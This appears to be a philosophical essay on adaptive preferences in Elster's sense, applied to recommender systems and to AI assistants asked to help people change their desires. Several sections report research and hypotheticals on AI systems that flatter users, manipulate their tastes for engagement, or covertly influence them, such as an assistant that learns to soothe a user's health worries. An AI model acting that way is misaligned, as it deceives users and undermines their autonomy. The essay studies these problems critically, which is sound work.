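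He adds that entrepreneurs in a market can introduce things that most people would have voted against, and that people's tastes then change so that they approve of them. Heifetz and Minelli describe something similar in their model of schooling. If a planner required everyone to get a little schooling in a society where people normally get none, the old would oppose him, but the young would thank him once they had grown up. Their thanks, like the labourer's approval of his move to the city, would be weak evidence that the planner was right.

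The theory handles the academy case better. Judged by Marta and Owen's tastes at the time, the closure made them both worse off, and their becoming content later does not make it an improvement. But the theory treats them alike, and Elster wanted to distinguish them.

### Rankings that never reverse, and opportunity for its own sake

*Time will tell* (2018) lists the work of the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel among attempts to infer preferences from inconsistent choices. Their criterion, published in 2009, considers both the available options and the conditions of each choice, such as which option a shop displayed first. It ranks x above y only if the person never picks y when x is available, whatever the conditions.

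Villagers would pick x over y, and workers would pick y over x, so the criterion doesn't rank village life against industrial life. By the figures above, both groups prefer z to y, so the criterion favours spreading the benefits of industry once industry has arrived. That is useful advice, but it doesn't settle whether industrialisation was good.

Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to leave out choices she has reason to distrust, for example because the person misunderstood the options. If she leaves out the villagers' choices as adapted, y ranks above x, but if she leaves out the workers' choices for the same reason, x ranks above y. To justify leaving out either group's choices, she would need to know how that group's preferences arose.

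Robert Sugden does not rely on a ranking of what people really prefer. In a 2004 article on his opportunity criterion and in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that it is good for people to have more opportunity to get whatever they may turn out to want, even if their wants are unstable. The closure took an option away from Marta and Owen without giving them a new one, so both lost opportunity, and the ministry can't excuse this by pointing out that they are no longer interested. Elster wanted to reach the same conclusion about the fox.

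It is an easy case, because the new menu is the old one with something missing. The Industrial Revolution, however, both added and removed options. Mill towns offered wages and shops that the villages lacked, but no common grazing and less control over one's working day. Judging which menu gave people more opportunity requires weighing these things against each other, and villagers and workers would weigh them differently. Sugden's view still gives a reason to regret that so many people lost the option of village life when they gained the option of mill work, since a country that offered both would have given them more opportunity than either alone.

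### Choosing how to see one's life

Bernheim and three colleagues come closest to a formal account of character planning in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021). In their model, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. When someone considers a new worldview, she gives weight both to how things look to her now and to how they would look after the change. The weight she gives to each depends on a trait they call mindset flexibility.

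Suppose again that Owen rated teaching history at 5 before he changed and at 12 afterwards. If he had judged only by his old outlook, two years of effort would have seemed pointless, because teaching would have been worth 5 either way. If he had given the two outlooks equal weight, he would have rated teaching with the new outlook at 8.5. The effort would then have been worth making if its burden on him came to less than 3.5.

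The same reasoning applies to a simplified version of the Industrial Revolution. Let f be the weight a person gives to the outlook she would adopt. A villager considering a move to a mill town values industrial life at 6(1 − f) + 8f. This is never more than 8, so she stays in the village, which she values at 10. A worker considering going back values village life at 4(1 − f) + 10f, against the 8 she has now. She goes back if f is more than two thirds, because she expects to enjoy the village once she sees it as villagers do.

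Elster's workers, who prefer industrial life, must therefore be giving at least a third of the weight to the outlook they already have. More flexible people would agree with the cardinal utilitarian that the village was better. Elster would object to their answer, as he does to the utilitarian's, because they have considered how satisfied each outlook would make them but not whether it would be their own.

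The calculation also leaves out whether a person knows that she is changing her outlook. Owen knew, and worked at it for two years. The same equations could describe a drive that moved Marta to the most comfortable outlook without her knowing it.

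## Recommender systems that select what people see

The ministry closed the academy's classes to everybody at once and announced the closure. A recommender system, the software that selects and orders what each user of a video app or social network sees, leaves out nearly everything on the platform. It leaves out different things for different people, and users get no notice of what they are missing. They can usually search for the rest, but only if they know what to look for.

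### How a feed narrows

*Recommended Selves* (Brown 2026) describes a typical system in four stages. The system removes items that break the platform's rules, narrows the rest (often millions) to about 500 that might interest the user, scores each one, and adjusts the order so that, for instance, one person's posts don't fill the list. The scores depend mainly on how similar users responded to similar items. In a simplified formula that Brown quotes, the score is the chance of a like, plus three times the chance of a comment, plus ten times the chance of a share, minus deductions for things like clickbait. A post with a 20 per cent chance of a like, a 5 per cent chance of a comment and a 2 per cent chance of a share would score 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.55 before deductions.

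Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied one of China's largest short-video platforms, where the system narrows billions of videos to several million, scores these, and sends the top 10 to 20 to the user's phone. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day and watches 120 of them for at least five seconds. Her reactions affect later scores, but she can't react to a video she never receives, so its score may stay low permanently even if she would have loved it. Anyone who takes her lack of clicks for a lack of interest makes the same mistake as the utilitarian who cites the fox's low opinion of the grapes as evidence that he loses nothing by not having them.

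### A small model of drifting taste

Suppose 55 per cent of Ruth's interest is in cooking videos and 45 per cent is in chess videos, and each week her taste moves a tenth of the way towards the mix in her feed. The table shows cooking's percentage share of her interest.

| What the feed contains | Start | 5 weeks | 10 weeks | 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the kind she currently prefers | 55 | 73 | 84 | 95 |
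| A mix that matches her taste | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Equal amounts of both | 55 | 53 | 52 | 51 |
| Only chess in the first week, then only the kind she prefers | 55 | 32 | 19 | 7 |

In the first row, a slight preference becomes almost exclusive. In the last row, the system wrongly treats Ruth as a chess enthusiast for one week. That lowers cooking to 49.5 per cent, so chess is her favourite from then on, and the system keeps showing it. Anyone who checked the system's predictions later would find them accurate.

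In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) analyse a similar loop. In their simulation, a user's interest in an item moves slightly up or down each time she sees it, depending on whether she clicks. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, her interest in an item that the system never stops showing will move arbitrarily far from where it began. Even a system that picks items at random has this effect, though slowly. Four other systems, each showing five items at a time, soon narrowed both the feed and the user's strongest interests to the five items that exposure reinforced most. Trying out random items can speed up this narrowing, because it uncovers the items whose appeal grows fastest. Jiang and colleagues suggest continually adding new items, so that no item has to appear very often.

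In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used Bernheim's model of chosen preferences to simulate users. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove users' tastes towards a single point. One that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree. When the recommendations were random, tastes stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

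Carroll and colleagues accept some changes of taste, so they use the way tastes drift under random recommendations as a rough standard of "natural" change and penalise a system when its users' tastes depart from that standard.

 

Ruth values cooking at 95 after 20 weeks of cooking videos. She would have valued it at 51 if she had seen an equal mix over the same period, so by this standard 44 points of her enthusiasm count as the system's influence.

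All these results depend on assumptions about how people respond to what they see. If Ruth tired of cooking after forty videos, for example, she would drift back towards chess.

### Whether any of this is sour grapes

A feed can limit people's options in several ways, and Elster's four conditions give different results for them.

| Case | Does a preference change? | Because an option is out of reach? | Without awareness? | To relieve frustration? |
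|---|---|---|---|---|
| A service withdraws a series, and a viewer who loved it comes to think it formulaic | Yes | Yes | Yes, if he doesn't notice why | Yes |
| The system never shows Ruth films about bridges, and she doesn't know they exist | Not clearly | In practice, yes | Yes | No |
| The system shows Ruth cooking videos every day, and she comes to love them | Yes | No | Often | No |

The first viewer is in Marta's position. He knew the series, wanted more of it and lost it. The recommender plays no part in this, since a television channel could also have dropped the series. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons's findings suggest that he would have wanted the series more if the service had said it might bring it back.

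Ruth would enjoy films about bridges, but she has never come across one. Unlike the fox who sees grapes he can't reach, she has no frustrated wish to get rid of and doesn't think badly of bridges. If a friend shows her one of these films, she may take to it at once.

Something like this may have happened on the Chinese platform. In 2022 it had 28 celebrities record short videos urging people to go to bed. For a randomly chosen group of users, it raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

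Luo and colleagues argue that the system had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked, and that it began recommending more when the users' response to the reminders revealed this. If that is right, the platform had missed a taste these users already had, and they had not adapted to the shortage. But usage data cannot rule out that the videos gave some of them a new taste.

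Ruth's love of cooking videos is closer to an acquired taste or a habit. Her desires changed because the videos were available, not because they were out of reach. Her love of them would be a sweet lemon if she had come to like them because she felt stuck with them, but she can always swipe to the next video.

### Whether to widen the concept

One reason to count Ruth's indifference to bridges as adaptive is that it causes the same trouble for anyone who judges by whether people's wants are satisfied. If the platform asks Ruth whether she is happy with her feed, she will say yes, but she might have said no if she had known what it left out. Another reason is that Elster meant his term to cover how preferences form as well as how they change. Ruth is also worse off than Marta in one way, because Marta knows what she has given up and could reconsider.

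On the other hand, everyone's wants depend on what they have come across. Nobody in 1750 wanted a gramophone, and it would be strange to call that sour grapes. If the concept covered every want limited by ignorance, it would cover nearly all wants, and we could no longer use it to identify what is wrong with Marta's. The drive also explains why Marta disparages music and has given up concerts she could still attend, while Ruth does nothing similar that needs explaining. Ruth may only need to see a film about bridges, but Marta has already heard plenty of music, so the remedies differ too.

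It seems better to keep the narrow concept and accept that Elster's objection to utilitarianism doesn't depend on it. Contentment can be poor evidence that people have lost nothing, even when they never felt a loss.

Recommenders can also make people aware of options. Brown mentions Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. Brown thinks such recommendations can help people understand themselves by raising questions, but warns that users can't see what the recommendations are based on. A man might conclude from his feed that he behaves like a gay man, when the system was responding only to his neighbourhood.

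### Training a system to maximise engagement

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a man, Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if he saw one. Judged by his tastes when he sees each video, the first conspiracy video is worth −100 to him and each later one 100. Suppose ordinary videos are always worth 0 to him. Two conspiracy videos total 0 and three total 100, so a system that maximises the total over three or more videos will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

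Bob has not planned his character, because he never set out to change what he wants. This is not a standard case of manipulation either, since the company wants Bob's time and its engineers may never have thought about his opinions. Training favours whatever increases engagement, and changing Bob's tastes happens to increase it. So the company's aim helps explain why his tastes changed, although nobody intended to change them.

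Recommender systems weaken one of Elster's arguments. He denied that people's resignation can be explained by its usefulness to their rulers, partly because rulers can't deliberately produce such desires. With a recommender, nobody has to know how to produce a desire. Training compares many ways of filling a feed and keeps those that work, so people may end up with certain tastes because those tastes are useful to the company.

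It is less clear that the training makes Bob any less autonomous. If a system had happened to show him the same videos at random, he would have changed in the same way and had as little say in it. But unlike a random system, one trained for engagement would go on to show him more of these videos, and might draw him back if he began to lose interest. The company is also responsible for choosing engagement as the goal, and it can't defend the result by saying that Bob now likes what he sees.

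Optimizing only for the next click doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that clickbait attracts clicks today but makes users distrust the recommendations later, so a system optimized over a longer period has a stronger incentive to avoid it.

### What feeds change in practice

Researchers can easily show that feeds change what people watch. To find out whether feeds also change what people want, they have mostly studied political attitudes.

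Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, report an experiment with 4,965 American users of X in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned people to the platform's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. After seven weeks, the effects were as follows, in standard deviations.

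| | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policies and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first two effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant. An effect of 0.12 is small. It would make the average person who switched more conservative than roughly 55 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

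People who switched to the algorithm were also more likely to follow conservative political activists. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that users keep following such accounts after the algorithm is switched off, which would help explain why switching it off did so little. Elster's test treats a change that survives the return of the old situation as a sign of learning, but the test is hard to apply here because the old situation doesn't fully return if a person's chronological feed now contains accounts that the algorithm introduced. The two columns also describe different people, who had originally chosen different feeds, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the same people switched the algorithm on and then off.

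Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on people's computers. For up to six months around the 2024 American election, 9,386 people saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, which did things like promote posts likely to appeal to both parties or add reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by about 0.03 of a standard deviation. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

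They contrast this with earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which found no effect on political attitudes from chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues that did reduce the gap in warmth, by 2.1 points. People also reported feeling about 5 points less angry while using a feed with fewer hostile posts, but their emotions showed no significant difference after the experiment.

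Measuring effects only on individuals may also miss changes in the debate as a whole. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a switch to chronological feeds and finds that the debate becomes less segregated, even though Gauthier and colleagues found no change in individual polarisation. The finding of less segregation comes from a model, not from another experiment on users.

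The field experiments are good evidence that some changes to feeds alter attitudes slightly and that many don't. They are weaker evidence about preferences in Elster's sense. Someone's policy priorities are close to preferences, but views about a war or a criminal investigation depend heavily on beliefs. A person may follow a new account only because they have discovered it. A better test would be to give people different feeds for some months, then offer them all the same wide choice, with a description of every item, and see whether they choose differently.

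### Preferences about how one's preferences change

People may welcome even a lasting change in their tastes. Ruth might be delighted that she came to love cooking through her feed. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that penalising "unnatural" shifts ignores this possibility. They argue that a system has to know which preferences people want to have in order to tell welcome shifts from unwelcome ones.

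Clicks can't show whether people want to watch what they watch. Brown imagines someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds. He may like such videos, think them a waste of time but find this one eye-catching, hate it, or have looked up because his wife was talking to him. There is some evidence that people often watch more than they want to. In an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that Brown cites, 78 per cent of participants set limits on their screen time that they could not easily override, and kept using them to the end without being paid to.

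Ashton and Franklin distinguish several higher-order preferences. A person can enjoy a film and wish he didn't, which they call a guilty pleasure. He can also want to acquire a preference he lacks. One of the two, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. And he can have *preference-change preferences*, which are about how his preferences change. He might be glad to acquire a taste by reading about it, but not through advertisements. In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues use Colburn's account of covert influence to make a similar contrast. They accept preference change through learning and character planning, but not through manipulation or induced addiction.

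Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could ask for consent before recommending something that would change a user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers what a film contains. It could also tell users what it has inferred about them. Someone who watched three musicals from the 1970s with a visiting aunt could then say that he doesn't especially like them.

Asking about each video would be impractical for someone who gets 400 a day, especially since any single video probably has a tiny effect that nobody can predict. It would be more practical to show Ruth once a month how her feed has changed and ask whether she wants it to keep focusing on cooking.

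A deeper problem, which Ashton and Franklin admit, is that a system might change people's higher-order preferences first and then get their consent. Higher-order preferences can also be suspect when they don't come from a recommender. The obedient wife, for example, might ask for a feed that makes her more obedient. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that adding higher-order preferences to a model of what people want doesn't remove the need for outside judgements about which wants are authentic. That is a fair objection to treating consent as sufficient, but asking Ruth would still be better than inferring everything from her clicks.

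### What to optimise when a system can change the person

Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask what a system should aim at if it can change the values by which people judge it. In their model, a person judges the system's actions by different values in different states of mind, and those actions affect which state comes next. If no course of action is best by every set of values, the mathematics doesn't determine which is best overall.

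They compare eight possible aims. The table applies these aims to three rounds in which a system could show Bob conspiracy videos. Doing nothing is worth 0 when judged by any of his tastes.

| What the system aims at | Value of three conspiracy videos | Does it show them? | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total, judged by his tastes at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Yes | It rewards creating tastes that are easy to satisfy |
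| The total, judged by his final tastes | 300 | Yes | It ignores his earlier objections |
| The total, judged by his initial tastes | −300 | No | It can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| The total, judged by the tastes he would have had without the system | −300 | No | It gives no credit for helping him improve on them |
| The total, judged by his tastes at each moment, without altering how they develop | Ruled out | No | It also rules out useful influence |
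| The next round only | −100 | No | It can still favour clickbait |
| The total, judged by tastes somebody has picked as the right ones | −300 or 300 | It depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| An outcome at least as good as inaction by all his possible tastes | −300 by one set, 300 by the other | No | It may permit almost nothing |

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that judging a system by a person's initial tastes isn't safe. In their example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life, but the system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

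The last aim in the table, which is the most cautious, allows a system to influence people only if the result is no worse than inaction when judged by every set of values they might come to have. A language tutor might pass this test if its pupils would be glad they had the lessons whether or not they came to love the language. But where people's possible values conflict as sharply as Bob's, the system can only leave them alone.

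Carroll and colleagues also note that the same figures can look quite different with another story behind them. Bob's figures would fit the man who went to the opera to please his wife, was bored at first and came to love it, and few people would think that she had wronged him. The figures show how much he values each evening before and after the change, but not whether he learned something, got used to it or gave way to pressure, so Elster's claim that ethics needs history applies here as well.

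The model also cannot directly represent preferences about how one's values change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that it might be extended so that people could value these changes as well as what the system does. Bob could then welcome a love of opera acquired in his wife's company and object to one acquired from a feed.

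## Asking an AI assistant for help in changing one's desires

People can tell an AI assistant which desires they would like to have, whereas a recommender system has to infer from their clicks whether they welcome a change in their tastes. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, from March and April 2026. In about 6 per cent of those it analysed, people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. Health and careers each made up about a quarter of these conversations, and relationships 12 per cent. The study did not count how often people wanted help in changing what they want, but such requests could come up under any of these topics.

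### Four requests

Four people each ask an AI assistant for help in changing their desires. Sam dislikes exercise and wants to enjoy it. Nadia's partner left her a year ago, and she wants to stop wanting him back. Leo has written four novels that nobody would publish, and he wants to make peace with that. Grace's husband keeps her bank card and decides which friends she may see, and she wants to be content at home.

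All four have a higher-order preference, act on it and intend the change, so by Elster's description they are all planning their characters. They differ in what they have lost and in what the assistant does for them.

Sam has lost nothing, so his request cannot lead to sour grapes. Ashton and Franklin mention people like him, who dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves, and hold that it would be wrong for a system to trap people in preferences they want to lose. The assistant still has to find out what he wants. Edelman and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns that, by health, a user means "vitality and joy" and not the longest possible life. If Sam means the same, the assistant might suggest dancing instead of a treadmill.

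Nadia, like Marta, has lost something she wanted. If the assistant helps her fill her evenings and see more of her friends, she is doing character planning with help. If she asks it to make up faults in her partner and reads the list every night, she is using it to produce sour grapes. She would know at first that the faults were made up, but she could forget, like the woman who told herself every morning that concerts were boring. A list of real faults that Nadia had overlooked would be different, because she would be learning something.

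Leo's case is the closest to Owen's, since he can go on admiring novels while coming to care about other work. But Owen knew that the academy had closed its classes, whereas Leo's four rejections do not prove that a fifth book would fail. An assistant that has only Leo's account may help him accept a limit that doesn't exist.

Grace resembles the prisoner who trained herself not to want to see her daughter, a change Zimmerman would call self-abnegation. Unlike the prisoner, though, Grace may be able to leave, and if the assistant makes her content, she may stop looking for a way out. Her wish to be content may itself be sour grapes, as Colburn suggested of the obedient wife's wish to obey. But if the assistant simply refused, she would be just as unhappy and no nearer to leaving. The assistant could help her get through the week and also ask whether she is safe, whether she has any money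 of her own, and whom she could ring.

### Whether coaching changes what people want

There is some evidence that an assistant could help Sam. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 54 people to use one of two versions of an exercise app for four weeks. One version included an AI coach, which asked people why they wanted to exercise and adjusted their plans when they missed a session. The other had similar plans and reminders but no AI. Both groups became more active, and the number of people who met the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled. People with the coach did not clearly exercise more than those without it.

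But people with the coach reported enjoying exercise more, and believed more strongly that what they did was good for them. This is much of what Sam asked for, and a trial that measured only steps and minutes would have missed it. The evidence is weak, since Jörke and colleagues did not test whether the survey differences could be due to chance. People with the coach also spent more than five times as long in the app, so the extra attention may explain part of the difference. All the participants were at least thinking about exercising more when they joined, so the trial shows little about people who have no such wish.

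Other trials measured mood or confidence, which are easy to confuse with desire, but someone can feel cheerful or capable and still not want to go running. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), an app for students supported their positive moods but made no significant difference to their negative ones. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who talked to a personalised chatbot over five sessions ended up no more confident in their abilities than people who used an ordinary one.

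### Consent to the result and to the method

Sam might make no progress for months, and then tell the assistant to make him like running by whatever means work, without telling him what it is doing. He would be like the man in Colburn's example who turns to "a master at covert preference change" and still counts as a planner because he decided to do so.

Colburn repeats Roger Crisp's example of a cosmetics brand that sells by linking itself to buyers' unconscious desire for adventure. The link works only while nobody states it, because telling people to wear this make-up if they are adventurous sounds silly. Suppose the assistant uses the same method on Sam. It notices that he longs for adventure, so for six weeks it mentions mountains and early mornings whenever running comes up. He begins to look forward to his runs.

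The talk of mountains may well be a covert influence in Colburn's sense, because it might no longer explain Sam's new liking once he knew about it. His request is not covert, since he remembers making it. Whether his liking is independent depends on which of these counts as the explanation, and Colburn's definition does not settle that. Colburn gives priority to the decision, which seems right if Sam would laugh on hearing about the mountains and go for his run, but less clearly right if he would feel tricked and lose interest.

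Sam's agreement to the result doesn't justify every method. The assistant could also have got him running by making him ashamed of his body, and he could reasonably complain about that even if he now loved to run. If he had instead agreed only to a method, such as chatting about sport every evening, he might have come away wanting to run marathons. That new desire might be harmless, as when someone takes a course out of curiosity and comes to love the subject, but he would not have planned it or asked for it.

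Sam therefore needs to agree to both. He can agree to the method in outline, as a patient agrees to an anaesthetic without approving each dose. He might allow undisclosed techniques for six weeks, rule out lies and shaming, and ask for a full account at the end. The account would also let him find out whether his liking lasts once he knows how it was produced. Ashton and Franklin think that people can be manipulated even when they know how it works, and that manipulation, unlike self-development, lacks the person's permission. On their view, an assistant that kept to Sam's terms would not be manipulating him.

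A person can also withdraw consent, or lose the wish behind it. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a takeaway. She could have avoided this conflict by telling the assistant at the start what to do if she changed her mind, such as waiting a day and asking again.

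In a second version of the story, the assistant has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. The Alice who asked for help would have been horrified, and she had agreed to neither the result nor the method. A waiting period would not help her, because by the time the takeaway arrives she has lost the wish to eat well that could have made her hesitate.

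### When the request was the assistant's idea

Suppose Nadia mentions only that she is sleeping badly, and the assistant suggests that she would be happier if she stopped wanting her partner back. She agrees and asks for help. If a friend had suggested the same thing, nobody would conclude that her wish to change wasn't her own. But a friend would not also run the programme for changing her desire, and no company would profit from the hours she spent on it.

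Conversations with an assistant can shift people's preferences even when nobody has asked for a change. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. This effect held even for people who had first asked for a human.

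These people had been refused what they wanted and came to favour what they got, which looks like a sweet lemon. But they also found the AI more supportive than they had expected, so they may have come to favour it because they learned what it was like. Those who talked to a stranger were likewise more inclined to choose a human next time. In another study, of 981 people who talked to ChatGPT daily for 28 days, preferences moved towards AI and away from humans only when the conversations turned personal.

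If Nadia's wish began as the assistant's suggestion, her agreement is weaker evidence that the wish is hers. Working on it together may also give her a new desire to confide in the assistant. She could wait a week and talk it over with somebody else before the assistant does anything.

### Desires that fade unattended

Nadia's longing is likely to fade only as a by-product of her being busy with other things. An assistant that asked every evening how much she still missed her partner would be repeating the check that kept Owen's longing alive. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) worry that assistants will discuss questions nobody can settle, such as whether a partner meant well, for as long as a user likes. Such discussions could keep people going over the past when they might otherwise have accepted it.

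However, an assistant could also check on a person's longing without making them think about it, which Owen could not do for himself. It could notice that Nadia had not mentioned her partner for three weeks and say nothing. If she had agreed in advance, it could also leave her partner out of its suggestions and steer her towards the evening class she keeps putting off. This is a modest version of Colburn's expert, and it works in secret because announcing each step would remind her of what she is trying to forget. The assistant can only arrange the conditions, though, and Nadia still has to go to the class and become interested in it.

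### Agreeing that the grapes were sour

Leo tells the assistant that publishing is a racket and that novels were never worth writing. The easiest reply is to agree with him, but that would help him persuade himself, which the fox in the fable had to do alone.

Researchers call this excessive agreement *sycophancy*. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,405 people that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. After one conversation with a flattering AI, people were more certain that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make up. They also trusted the AI more and were more eager to use it again. The researchers also gave 11 AI models about 2,000 stories from an online forum in which most readers had blamed the writer, and the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them.

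Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 per cent of the conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. The rate was 18 per cent when people argued with Claude's answer and 9 per cent when they did not. Anthropic then trained its models on invented conversations about relationships. In tests on that topic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, though the company says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from this training.

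The experiment is only indirect evidence about Leo, because it was about who was in the right rather than about lost options. But his position is similar, since he finds a belief comforting and receives what looks like a second opinion in its favour. Leo already needed to think less of novels before he asked the assistant, and the assistant removed a check on that need, such as a friend reminding him how much he used to love them. If he had still loved novels when he arrived, and the assistant had cheered him up by disparaging them, it would have created the sour grapes itself.

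Automatic disagreement would be no better. Novels do pay badly, and Leo may have good reason to mind this more at forty than he did at twenty-five. The assistant can agree that another attempt isn't worth it for him without agreeing that writing novels was never worth it for anyone. If Leo holds only the first opinion, he could end up like Owen, who gave up the piano and still thinks highly of music. Breakey calls the second opinion sour grapes.

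### Regret and the lack of it

If a change is a person's own, one might expect her to stand by it later. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to look for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In about 18 of every 100,000, users seemed to have acted against their own values on the assistant's guidance. Many had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 48 of every 100,000, users had adopted a distorted view of reality, such as a belief in a conspiracy against them. Most of these users said they still believed it and expressed no regret.

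We would expect this difference if people can regret a change only by standards that the change left intact. Sending a bad message doesn't alter the sender's values, so she can see that the message was not like her. Someone who has adopted a new view of the world judges by that view, and Bruckner's test of endorsement had the same problem with the obedient wife. Sharma and colleagues found no clear case in which Claude had distorted a user's value judgements, but they warn against taking comfort from this because they could see only what users said within the same conversation. Users also gave above-average ratings to conversations with more risk of these harms, so a company that trained its models on ratings alone might make the problem worse.

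People may judge better when they can see a record of what they have done. Cheng and colleagues analysed about 140,000 messages from 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. They distinguished asking an assistant to decide ("What should my fitness goals be?") from asking it for options to choose between. The share of messages in which people left a judgement, a decision or the wording of a message to the assistant rose between December 2022 and August 2026. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their own most common way of using the assistant. After seeing the analysis, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said they used it about the right amount. They were judging how much they relied on the assistant, not any desire it had given them.

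### Developers' rules

AI companies publish documents on how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it matters whether users would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on the model. It adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users or steer them in pursuit of the models' own agenda.

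Anthropic's first rule is close to Bruckner's test and its second is close to Colburn's, so the rules face similar difficulties. Grace might well endorse her reliance on an assistant that was teaching her to be content. The disclosure rule would protect Alice from an assistant that quietly soothed her worries. It might also seem to forbid the talk of mountains that Sam had asked for, unless describing the method to him in advance counts as disclosing it.

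A model also has to interpret these rules. Anthropic says that good guidance should be honest and preserve the user's autonomy, but that these principles are more nuanced than avoiding sycophancy and it has only begun to monitor them. In the training on relationships, one copy of Claude graded another's answers against the constitution. Edelman and colleagues object that rules written as ordinary text, including the Model Spec, do not specify what values are. That omission hardly matters for most requests, but in Grace's case, respecting her autonomy could mean either doing what she asks or asking her where the wish came from.

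Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, count a person as empowered in her situation if her beliefs about it are accurate, her value judgements are true to her own values, and her actions fit those values. They say that even a prisoner can meet this standard, much as Epictetus thought a slave could be free, and they accept that someone can meet it while her circumstances go against what she values. An assistant that aimed only at this kind of empowerment would tell Grace about a women's refuge if she wrongly believed there was none nearby. If she knew about the refuge and no longer wanted to go, the assistant would have to work out whether that was true to her own values. Those values may have come from living with her husband, and Sharma and colleagues do not explain how to tell in that case.
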